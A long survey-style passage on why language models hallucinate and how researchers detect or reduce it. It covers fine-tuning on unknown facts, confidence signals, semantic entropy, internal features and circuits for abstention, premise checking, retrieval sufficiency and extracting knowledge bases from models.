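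The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the examples, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm. With longer training, they reduced accuracy. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy on new questions fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. When every example was unknown, accuracy on facts the base model had known very well fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

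Accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for every 10% of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, according to a simple formula that fitted the results closely. Accuracy also fell on unrelated subjects. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

Removing the unknown examples prevented most of this decline. Replacing their answers with "I don't know" did too, but the model then left over 40% of the test questions unanswered. Training only on the best-known facts gave worse overall results than training on facts the model could recall only some of the time.

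### Forgetting or a habit of guessing?

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was probably learning to give answers it had no basis for. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for a different explanation, that new facts interfere with old ones.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Before this training, their main model already knew the tested facts well. It answered 78.0% of the test questions correctly after training on a mixture of known and unknown facts, and 95.8% after training on known facts alone.

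They then taught models facts about invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning about the places with realistic names made the models forget facts about real cities, and they forgot more as the number of new facts grew. Learning about the places with codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. This suggests that the forgetting was not caused by a general habit of guessing or a lack of room for more facts, since either should have caused similar forgetting with the codes.

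Other work suggests that learning new facts can disrupt what a model has already learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding that after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to produce the words in the new answers, even in irrelevant contexts. According to *PRISM* (2026), Ghosal and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it has stored poorly can lead it to give generic answers even when it has stored the right one.

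Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the forgetting by penalizing the model when its probabilities moved too far from those of an earlier copy of itself. Accuracy on the old facts fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Without the penalty, when the model was trained on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak but only 2.6 points from its starting level, so the problem may be milder in normal use.

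Interference explains why a model loses facts it once had. Kaplan and colleagues tested for forgetting only on facts the model had known, so interference doesn't explain why a model answers when it never had the fact. A habit of guessing could still contribute in that case. Gekhman and colleagues cite a finding by Kang and colleagues (2024) that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in its training. If those answers were confident statements, its reply will be one too.

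### Removing facts the model cannot recall

Ordinary fine-tuning data contains many examples that state facts the model doesn't know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in 3,468 crowdsourced examples into separate claims. For each claim that required factual knowledge, a second language model wrote five questions, and the base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered each twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew an answer that supported it and no more than two drew an answer that contradicted it. About a fifth of the claims failed this test.

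The second model then rewrote the training answers to leave out the unknown claims. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on the new answers and asked it for short biographies of 500 people. They also tried an older method, FLAME, which uses the base model's own answers as training data.

| Training answers | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|
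| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Base model's own (FLAME) | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Rewritten without unknown claims | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME did not help, probably because the base model's own answers already contain hallucinations. Removing the unknown claims made the biographies more reliable, but the model declined about half of them and gave about half as many supported facts in total. Some of the extra refusals may be copied from the rewriting program, which could replace an answer with a refusal if too little of it remained.

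When the model declined to write a person's biography, the ordinarily fine-tuned version had nearly always hallucinated about that person. In another test, on 500 subjects ranging from computing to geography, the model also declined to describe some well-known ones.

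## Can a language model's own signals show what it knows?

A language model never gets an empty result, but it may still behave differently when it has learned a fact than when it is inventing one. Researchers have looked for this difference in the model's stated confidence, the agreement between its repeated answers, its estimates of its own accuracy, and the numbers it computes before it answers. Anyone who can question a model can ask how confident it is, but reading its internal numbers requires access to its parameters. The makers of the leading models keep these private, so most research on internal numbers uses small open models.

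Many of these studies score a signal by its AUROC. When the signal is meant to separate right answers from wrong ones, this is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The AUROC measures only ranking, so a signal can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

### Asking the model how sure it is

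Users can prompt a model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage, or to explain the answer before stating the percentage. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that, in models trained on people's ratings of their replies, these percentages could be better calibrated than the probabilities the models gave to the words of their answers.

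Models' stated confidence is usually too high. The same survey reports that models remain confident on unfamiliar topics while answering poorly, and that they rarely express doubt, possibly because their training text contains little of it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's small model Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various basketball players, films, cities and songs. The model leaned towards "yes" even when it had answered every test question about the player, film, city or song incorrectly.

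Stated confidence is therefore least reliable on new subjects, where users need it most. Even if a stated confidence of 40% were well calibrated, users could not tell from it whether the model lacked the fact, had trouble recalling it or found the question ambiguous.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and sometimes they express doubt in that working but answer anyway. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this doubt as a signal to stop the model early. They removed necessary information from copies of 400 school mathematics problems and compared how four models worked through the complete and incomplete versions. They found 102 phrases typical of the models' working on the incomplete versions, such as "impossible to determine". Their program counts these phrases as a model writes and stops the model if they become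 unusually frequent.

The program needs only answerable problems to set its limit. Suppose a developer records the highest frequency reached in a model's working for each of 99 such problems. The limit is the 95th smallest of these values. A new answerable problem of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its highest frequency has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. This method is called conformal prediction, and Chen and colleagues used it to detect mistakes in choosing tables.

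The guarantee limits how often the program stops a model on an answerable question, but does not determine how many unanswerable ones it catches. It no longer holds if new problems differ from those used to set the limit. Xie and colleagues tested the program on different kinds of problem from these, and report the largest gains in mathematics. The phrases came from problems with missing information, so they may not appear when a model invents somebody's birthday.

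### Comparing several answers

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) try to detect one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is wrong and arbitrary, so the model could easily have given a different one. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday fit this description.

Their method asks a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, if group *i* contains a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of the answers, the semantic entropy is

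−Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>.

The table gives three hypothetical sets of five answers.

| Question | Answers | Entropy by wording | Entropy by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra; Canberra; It is Canberra; The capital is Canberra; Canberra, Australia | 1.92 | 0 |
| When is an obscure person's birthday? | 3 July; 3 July; 15 June; 1 January; 9 March | 1.92 | 1.92 |
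| In which city was Barack Obama born? | Chicago, five times | 0 | 0 |

For the birthday question, one group has two of the five answers and three groups have one each. The entropy is −0.4 log<sub>2</sub> 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2, or 0.53 + 1.39 = 1.92. Grouping the answers by wording would give the capital question the same entropy, although the model clearly knows the capital.

All five answers to the last question are wrong, since Obama was born in Honolulu, but their entropy is zero. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* to show how a strong association can mislead a model. Obama's name often appears near Chicago in the training text, so a model may answer Chicago every time. Such an error isn't arbitrary, so it doesn't meet Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation. Cheang and colleagues found that methods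 based on consistency struggle to detect these errors.

High entropy doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact either. A model that knows when both world wars ended might answer "When did the world war end?" with 1918 half the time and 1945 the other half, for an entropy of 1. The *Knowledge Boundary* survey describes one remedy, which is to clarify the question and measure again. If the model always answers 1918 when asked about the First World War and 1945 when asked about the Second, the entropy falls to 0, so all of it came from the ambiguity. Any entropy that remains after clarification is a better sign of missing knowledge, but many methods don't distinguish it from entropy caused by ambiguity.

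Semantic entropy requires no training, so a developer can apply it unchanged to a new subject. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it detected errors better than word probabilities did, in both short and long answers. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested it on four models from the Polish Bielik family, using five answers per question. Semantic entropy separated questions about famous athletes from questions about invented ones with an AUROC of 0.71–0.83, and right from wrong answers about the famous athletes with an AUROC of up to 0.87.

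Semantic entropy did far worse when *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Its AUROC averaged about 0.53 across ten models. One possible reason is that a model replying "I don't know" five times also has an entropy of zero.

### Training a model to estimate its own accuracy

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied two ways for a model to estimate its own accuracy. In one, the model answers a question and then assigns a probability to that answer being correct. In the other, it estimates whether it knows the answer to a question at all.

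If a model would answer a question correctly in seven attempts out of ten, its estimate of whether it knows the answer should be about 70%. Its estimate that a particular answer is correct should be high if that answer is right and low if it is wrong. A system could use the first estimate to decide whether to search for documents before answering, and the second to choose among several attempts. Brzezinka summarises the 2022 result as showing that models can largely predict whether they know an answer.

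Kapoor and colleagues took a less optimistic view in their 2024 paper, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. Cheang and colleagues cite it among several papers that found even the best models poorly calibrated. Ordinary training text teaches a model little about the gaps in its own knowledge, so the model needs examples that record whether it answered correctly. Someone has to create those examples by testing that particular model.

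The estimate may then work only for questions like those in the examples. Brzezinka cites a 2025 finding by Orgad and colleagues that classifiers trained to detect errors from a model's internal numbers failed to generalise across datasets. In another successor to the 2022 work, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) used only a model's internal numbers to predict whether its answer would be right, before it had written anything. They used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

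A classifier trained on right and wrong answers learns to predict mistakes of every kind. It cannot distinguish mistakes caused by a missing fact from those caused by a difficult question unless its training examples also record why each answer was wrong.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a more specific signal in Gemma 2's hidden states. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state *x* as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

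*x* ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*.

Each *d* is a fixed pattern called a feature, *a* is its strength, and *b* is a constant. For any one text, nearly all the strengths are zero, which makes it easier to work out what a feature responds to.

They asked the model about players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature in each category, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. They chose the known-name feature by comparing each feature's lowest score across the four categories and taking the highest, so that it had to work for all four. They found an unknown-name feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

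The known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name feature was also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by adding a large multiple of a feature to the hidden states from the last part of the name to the end of the question. Adding the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as one about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced abstention slightly and, in one case, made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. When they altered the parameters so that the model could no longer produce the unknown-name feature, it abstained much less often.

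The features came from the base model, but they also affected the chat version, which Google had fine-tuned to decline some questions. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning made use of a signal the base model already had. They also found that the unknown-name feature weakened attention from the end of the prompt to the name. Attention carries information between words, and the model normally uses this connection to retrieve facts about a name. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

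### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model can recognise a name without being able to answer a particular question about it. Ferrando and colleagues count a film's name as "known" if the model gets two facts about the film right, even if it cannot name the director. Brzezinka cites work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) that traced some hallucinations to "known answer" features activating when they should not.

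Brzezinka measured recognition and accuracy separately in the Bielik models, using 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones in each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). A probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal numbers, separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. Related measures also separated famous names from obscure real ones, so odd spellings alone did not explain the results.

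The signal generalized well to new subjects. Probes trained on one category and tested on another had average AUROCs of 0.92–0.99, depending on the model. The only large drops involved cities, and they mostly disappeared when the questions about cities and people had the same wording.

However, the models could not always describe the athletes they recognised. The strict count below requires five correct answers out of five, while the lenient count allows for harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit.

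| Model size (parameters) | Famous athletes described correctly, strict | Famous athletes described correctly, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separated famous from invented names almost perfectly but described none of the famous athletes correctly by the strict count. In a typical mistake, it identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly but added a world championship he never won. A system that answered whenever it recognised a name would still make such mistakes.

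The models rarely acted on the signal, even when a name was invented. They gave 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who did not exist. Only the largest model declined to answer, and it did so twice.

### Does the model use these features?

Adding a large amount of a feature can change a model's answers even if the model does not normally rely on that feature. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this by repeating part of Ferrando and colleagues' experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The original method raised the model's abstention rate on unknown names from 33% to 79%, but the amount of the feature it added was about twice the size of the hidden state.

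They then set the unknown-name feature to a high value within its natural range, only at the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pushing the feature beyond its natural range raised abstention by 12 points.

Another test compared a common and a rare name for the same thing, such as the video game title "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one produced nearly the same gain, 10.6 points, while copying only the known-name feature produced none. The hidden state therefore contained useful information about the name that this feature alone did not.

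Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026) found a similar gap using questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe perfectly separated these from questions about real things. But when they added the average difference between the two groups' hidden states during generation, the model invented more answers instead of fewer. Adding a different pattern, built from words that often begin a refusal, worked better. After adjusting it, they raised refusals on 30 plausible-sounding invented questions from 13% to 60%, while the model wrongly refused 1.8% of questions about real things.

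These results weaken the claim that Gemma abstains because of one particular feature. The signal can still be useful, because a separate program can read it and decide whether to send the model's answer to the user.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The questions came from three datasets: KUQ, whose unanswerable questions have no definite answer; SQuAD 2.0, with its misleading paragraphs; and MuSiQue, whose questions require several documents, one of which may be missing.

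Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score of any word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any word that would begin an abstention. If this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, the margin in Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25, which made the leading answer word about 26 times (*e*<sup>3.25</sup>) as likely as the leading abstention word. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

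The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had some information about which questions were answerable. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Each layer of these models contains attention heads and a block that processes each word separately. These components all add their outputs to the hidden state, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. Nguyen and colleagues gave each component a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), and trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with pressure to turn every dial up and once with pressure to turn them all down. Most dials moved in the direction of the pressure. The team labelled components that stayed on despite the downward pressure "commitment"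 components, and those that stayed off despite the upward pressure "abstention" components.

Together these made up the commit-abstain circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%). Commitment components tended to be in earlier layers and abstention components in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer unanswerable questions because the signal to abstain comes late and is too weak to reverse the earlier push towards answering.

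They tested this by changing the strength of the components. In the table, the moderate increase was at most threefold.

| Change | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Moderately stronger commitment components | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Moderately stronger abstention components | 41.5% | 19.7% |

When the commitment components were made ten times as strong, the models almost never declined an answerable question. But they still answered unanswerable questions even when the abstention components were made a thousand times as strong.

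Removing components gave a less clear result. As expected, removing the abstention components switched more replies from abstaining to answering (17.1%) than from answering to abstaining (7.8%). But removing the commitment components also switched more replies towards answering (31.7%) than towards abstaining (3.4%), and it made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The commitment components evidently help the model make that distinction as well as pushing it to answer.

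Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components to decide when a model should abstain. This raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and reduced the share of answerable questions the model declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of classifier trained on an equal number of components outside the circuit gave almost no improvement. HaMI, an existing detector that uses whole hidden states, averaged about 79%, so most of the gain was available without finding the circuit.

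The classifier was also more accurate than the margin on two new datasets, by an average of 6.9 points. These tests included two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

The three main datasets test for questions that nobody can answer or whose supporting text is missing, so they do not show whether the circuit would detect an ordinary fact that the model never learned, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions.

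### Do internal signals track truth or only recall?

Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, true or false. They put 12,293 questions based on Wikidata facts to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. If blocking changed a wrong answer more than the average right answer, they attributed the error to a strong association with the name, such as that between Obama and Chicago. They classed the other errors as unassociated.

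The table gives the AUROC of several signals for separating each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the question | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

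The signals detect unassociated errors well but associated errors poorly, with two of them doing no better than chance. This is partly by definition, because Cheang and colleagues classed errors as associated when they depended on the name as strongly as correct answers do. But the hidden states at the name and at the end of the question also resembled those for correct answers, even though the selection did not use these states directly.

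A signal of recall is still useful for detecting missing knowledge, because a model that cannot recall anything relevant has good reason to abstain. About 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, including most of its errors about obscure people and places.

Some evidence also suggests that models register more than familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature in an older Gemma model that predicted which of the model's answers would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) describes a test in which models had to recall all of a person's diary entries, and no others. To succeed, a model must stop after the right number of entries, which it could not determine from the familiarity of the name alone. Every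 kind of model tested succeeded once it was large enough.

Neither result solves the problem of associated errors, which are more common for well-known subjects. Among Llama's answers about the most popular subjects, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated ones, so about three in ten mistakes were hard to detect from the model's own signals. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources, such as retrieved documents.

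## Which database techniques carry over to language models?

The database techniques relied on things a language model lacks, such as a schema, searchable records or somebody's assurance that a list is complete. Some of these techniques still work if a developer connects the model to an outside source. A few never needed a list and can use the model's own signals.

### Refusing everything outside a fixed set of questions

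PRECISE declined any question it could not match to its database word by word. GROUNDER applies the same principle to a fixed set of question templates, and uses a language model only to talk to the user. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) reports that retail sales staff used GROUNDER for about two years to look up sales, stock and visitor numbers.

A template is a question with blanks, such as "What are the [product] sales by [type of store] in [city]?" GROUNDER had a few thousand of them. For each one, somebody who knew the database recorded which table to search, which column each blank referred to and how to add up the figures. A typical conversation has four steps:

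1. The user types "sales". This fills only one blank, so GROUNDER asks for more details, in words supplied by the language model.
2. The user adds "phones, premium-tier stores, Riverton", which completes a template.
3. GROUNDER displays the whole question, "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?", and asks whether it is correct.
4. If the user agrees, a fixed program writes the SQL, the database calculates the figure, and GROUNDER inserts it into a sentence.

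If the details fit no template, GROUNDER lists the nearest questions it can answer. Wu calls this structural abstention, because the system cannot express an unanswerable question and needs no confidence score to reject it. A system that uses statistical abstention, such as Chow's rule, starts with a candidate answer and estimates whether to trust it.

The templates can also reveal that a seemingly clear question is unclear. Some stores in the database are classed as both premium-tier and standard, so adding the sales of the two classes would count those stores twice. GROUNDER has no template for combining the classes, so it asks the user to choose one. A language model writing its own SQL might return the inflated total without warning the user.

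The third step addresses a weakness of PRECISE, which could misread "HP jobs" without the user noticing. But users may agree without reading carefully, and a badly written template will give wrong answers with no warning.

The main drawback of GROUNDER's templates is their limited range. Each new kind of question requires a new template, so GROUNDER would constantly fail to answer questions from an analyst exploring an unfamiliar problem. Wu's team tried training a language model to write the SQL, using questions and queries that GROUNDER had collected. The model handled a broader range of questions but did not indicate which queries were wrong, and the team never deployed it. Late in the project, they began moving to a language model that looked up names and dates with search tools and then wrote its own SQL. The database still did the arithmetic, but a wrong query could again produce a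 fluent wrong answer.

Wu gives no accuracy figures, and the team never recorded how often GROUNDER answered, asked for details or declined. No one has tested the central claim that users notice more of the failures in a system like this than in one that generates its own queries. However, the design does show that refusal by construction can work alongside a language model, as long as a database supplies the facts.

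### Checking what a question presumes

CO-OP found a false presumption by running parts of a failed query until it reached the smallest part that returned nothing. A question about a text has no database query to break into parts. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) tried to find false presumptions using written statements instead. The question in their title presumes that a linguist invented the lightbulb, and in January 2021 Google answered it with "Thomas Edison".

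They first estimated how often such presumptions explain an unanswerable question. Natural Questions is a dataset of real search queries, each paired with a Wikipedia page. Two of the researchers examined 100 unanswerable queries that used question words such as "who" or "when", and agreed that 30 contained a presumption the page did not support. One query asked for the stock symbol of Mars candy, but Mars has no publicly traded shares. Queries with such question words make up about 69% of the dataset, so the overall estimate is 30% of 69%, or roughly 21%. This does not count any unsupported presumptions in other kinds of question.

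Their program used grammatical rules to write out a question's presumptions, checked each against the Wikipedia page, and told the user which one it could not verify. The rules produced a valid presumption 83% of the time, but they also turned "Bachelor's degree" into the claim that "Bachelor" has a "degree". Checking was much harder. The best method classified 79% of presumptions correctly, compared with 78% for giving every presumption the more common label.

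Five raters compared possible replies to 100 questions, using explanations that the researchers had written by hand. They preferred a reply that named the unsupported presumption to a bare statement that the question was unanswerable. Like CO-OP's "I don't know of any", the program's wording, "we could not verify that", is cautious because a fact missing from one page may still be true.

Newer models often lose that caution when someone asks them to check. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested how well several models judge true and false presumptions. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning. The last two columns apply those results to 1,000 questions, assuming each contains one presumption and 13% of the presumptions are false.

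| Subject | Web search | False presumptions rejected | True presumptions accepted | Right corrections | Wrong corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | No | 92% | 74% | 120 | 226 |
| Wikidata facts | Yes | 94% | 76% | 122 | 206 |
| Cancer | No | 93% | 33% | 121 | 585 |
| Cancer | Yes | 96% | 31% | 125 | 600 |

Because most presumptions are true, wrong corrections outnumber right ones in every row. Wang and colleagues found that the checkers tended to reject whatever they could not confirm. In effect, the checkers applied the closed-world assumption to incomplete evidence.

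The 13% comes from 100 questions that people had asked a chatbot. Wang and colleagues contrast it with the 21% from Natural Questions, but the 21% is a share of only the unanswerable questions. About half of the questions in that dataset are unanswerable, so the share of all its questions is closer to 11%, which roughly agrees with the 13%. False presumptions may be more common in subjects such as medicine, where the people asking know less.

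Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% figure and found that simply answering the question scored best overall. However, their score for ordinary questions measures only whether the model wrongly corrected the asker, so a wrong answer can still get full marks if it doesn't correct the asker.

When models aren't asked to check a question's premises, they tend to make the opposite mistake and accept false ones. Eleven models tested on *RPCBench* (2026) detected only about half of the flawed premises in requests for recommendations, though most could locate a flaw once they had detected it. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a language model already running on users' devices invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, and it declined less than 1% of ordinary questions. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models often leave a false claim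 uncorrected when it forms part of a routine task, even when they have the knowledge to correct it. One test prompt asked for a discussion of the controversy over GPT-4's release in 2019, although OpenAI released it in 2023.

Language models can therefore list presumptions, which CO-OP could do only for words in its query. Checking those presumptions still requires a reliable source, and web search alone has not made the checks reliable.

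### Retrieved text as a bounded source

Retrieval looks like the simplest way to give a language model something to search. A program finds the passages in a collection that best match the question and gives them to the model with the question. If the passages do not contain the answer, the system could in principle decline to answer.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether a text is sufficient to answer a question: it must contain enough information to support a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

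The test does not require anyone to know the right answer, so a system can use it on new questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. But sufficient text can still be wrong. For example, a page that gives the wrong birthplace for someone is sufficient for a question about where they were born.

Text can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it, and this is common. In one dataset whose questions require several facts, 55.4% of questions came with insufficient text. Language models from 2024 often answered such questions wrongly instead of abstaining. Even when the text was sufficient, wrong answers usually outnumbered abstentions.

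Retrieval also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the text often contains the answer.

### Why retrieval does not restore a closed world

A system can conclude "no" from an empty database result only if the source is complete and the search finds every relevant record. To decline reliably, it must also take its answers only from that source. Retrieval for language models usually guarantees none of these conditions.

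Suppose the small college replaces its table with a handbook, and somebody asks who teaches Chemistry. The table would have returned a blank. A search of the handbook would probably return the closest passages, such as one about the Chemistry room and another about Lindqvist's Botany course. These passages are relevant but don't contain the answer. A language model given them might decline to answer, name Lindqvist as the Chemistry teacher, or supply a name it learned in training.

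The last possibility is hard to forbid because it is often useful. In tests by Joren and colleagues, models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, so guessing was often enough. In other cases, the text supplied one fact and the model supplied the other. For example, the text might name an actress in a television series but not the role that the question asked for.

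A system that declined to answer whenever the text was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to predict which answers were wrong. For most answer rates, this was at least as accurate as using confidence alone, and it raised accuracy among answered questions by up to 10%. The method makes retrieval safer by deciding statistically when to abstain, so it does not recreate the guarantee of a closed source.

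When a question has no answer in any source, it is harmful for a model to abstain any less often. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool. Their test has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or are too vague ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

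| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 54.7% | 47.7% |

The study reports these changes as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss relative to the starting figures. In percentage points, the gain is 13.3 and the loss is 7.0.

The average drop in abstention also depends heavily on one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' rates fell by only about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Differences this small may partly reflect errors by the automatic judge, whose ratings matched those of human reviewers 84% of the time. The published average without search is also about a point higher than the average calculated from the nine models' individual figures.

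A separate experiment varied the number of searches allowed, from none to 19. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, but the model kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones.

Xie and colleagues also found that models abstained more when the search results included negative evidence, meaning text that indicates why the question has no answer. Like Wikidata's "no value" entry, such text records an absence explicitly, so a system can find it. But Kim and colleagues note that writers rarely state negative facts. For example, few pages mention that Mars candy has no stock symbol.

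### Writing out what a model knows

Another approach is to turn the model's knowledge into a database. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to list facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush as triples. The model then identified the named entities in its answers, such as MIT, and a program queried it about each one in turn. This took 27 hours and, with trial runs, cost $3,500. It produced GPTKB, a knowledge base of 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities.

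Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the process with GPT-4.1 for $14,000. The resulting knowledge base could answer questions about the model that the model could not. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew and got no usable number, while the extracted knowledge base listed 1,200,692.

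These lists contain many errors, so their entries are better described as the model's beliefs than as facts. Ghosh and colleagues put the accuracy of the GPT-4.1 version at 75%. For the original GPTKB, a second model checked 1,000 triples against web search results and classified 31% as supported, 61% as plausible but unconfirmed, 1% as implausible and 7% as false.

The lists are also incomplete. Hu and colleagues asked about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In one group of 52 runs, the model gave about 21 triples per run but 79 different ones in total. Another 32 runs gave about 38 triples each. Some differences were only in wording, but a single run clearly left out facts that the model would give on another attempt.

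Facts may also appear in only one direction. Of 318,000 triples naming somebody's spouse, only about 8,000 had a matching triple for the other partner. A missing entry for one partner therefore doesn't show that the marriage is missing from the model.

The original extraction stopped at a fixed depth, so it could not show whether the process would ever end. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tested this on narrower subjects, including ancient Babylon. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all ten Babylon runs ended, after about three hours and 1,670 entities on average. Runs in Italian, German and French were still running after 96 hours, mostly producing new variants of names they already had. Llama 4 Scout had listed about 440,000 entities by then, many of them invented or irrelevant. Another model kept adding the syllable "mu" to a Babylonian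 name and counting each result as a new entity.

Even the runs that ended did not agree closely. Only about a third of the entity names that appeared in either of two English runs about Babylon appeared in both. Well-known entities matched more often, and many of the names that didn't match were close in meaning, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk".

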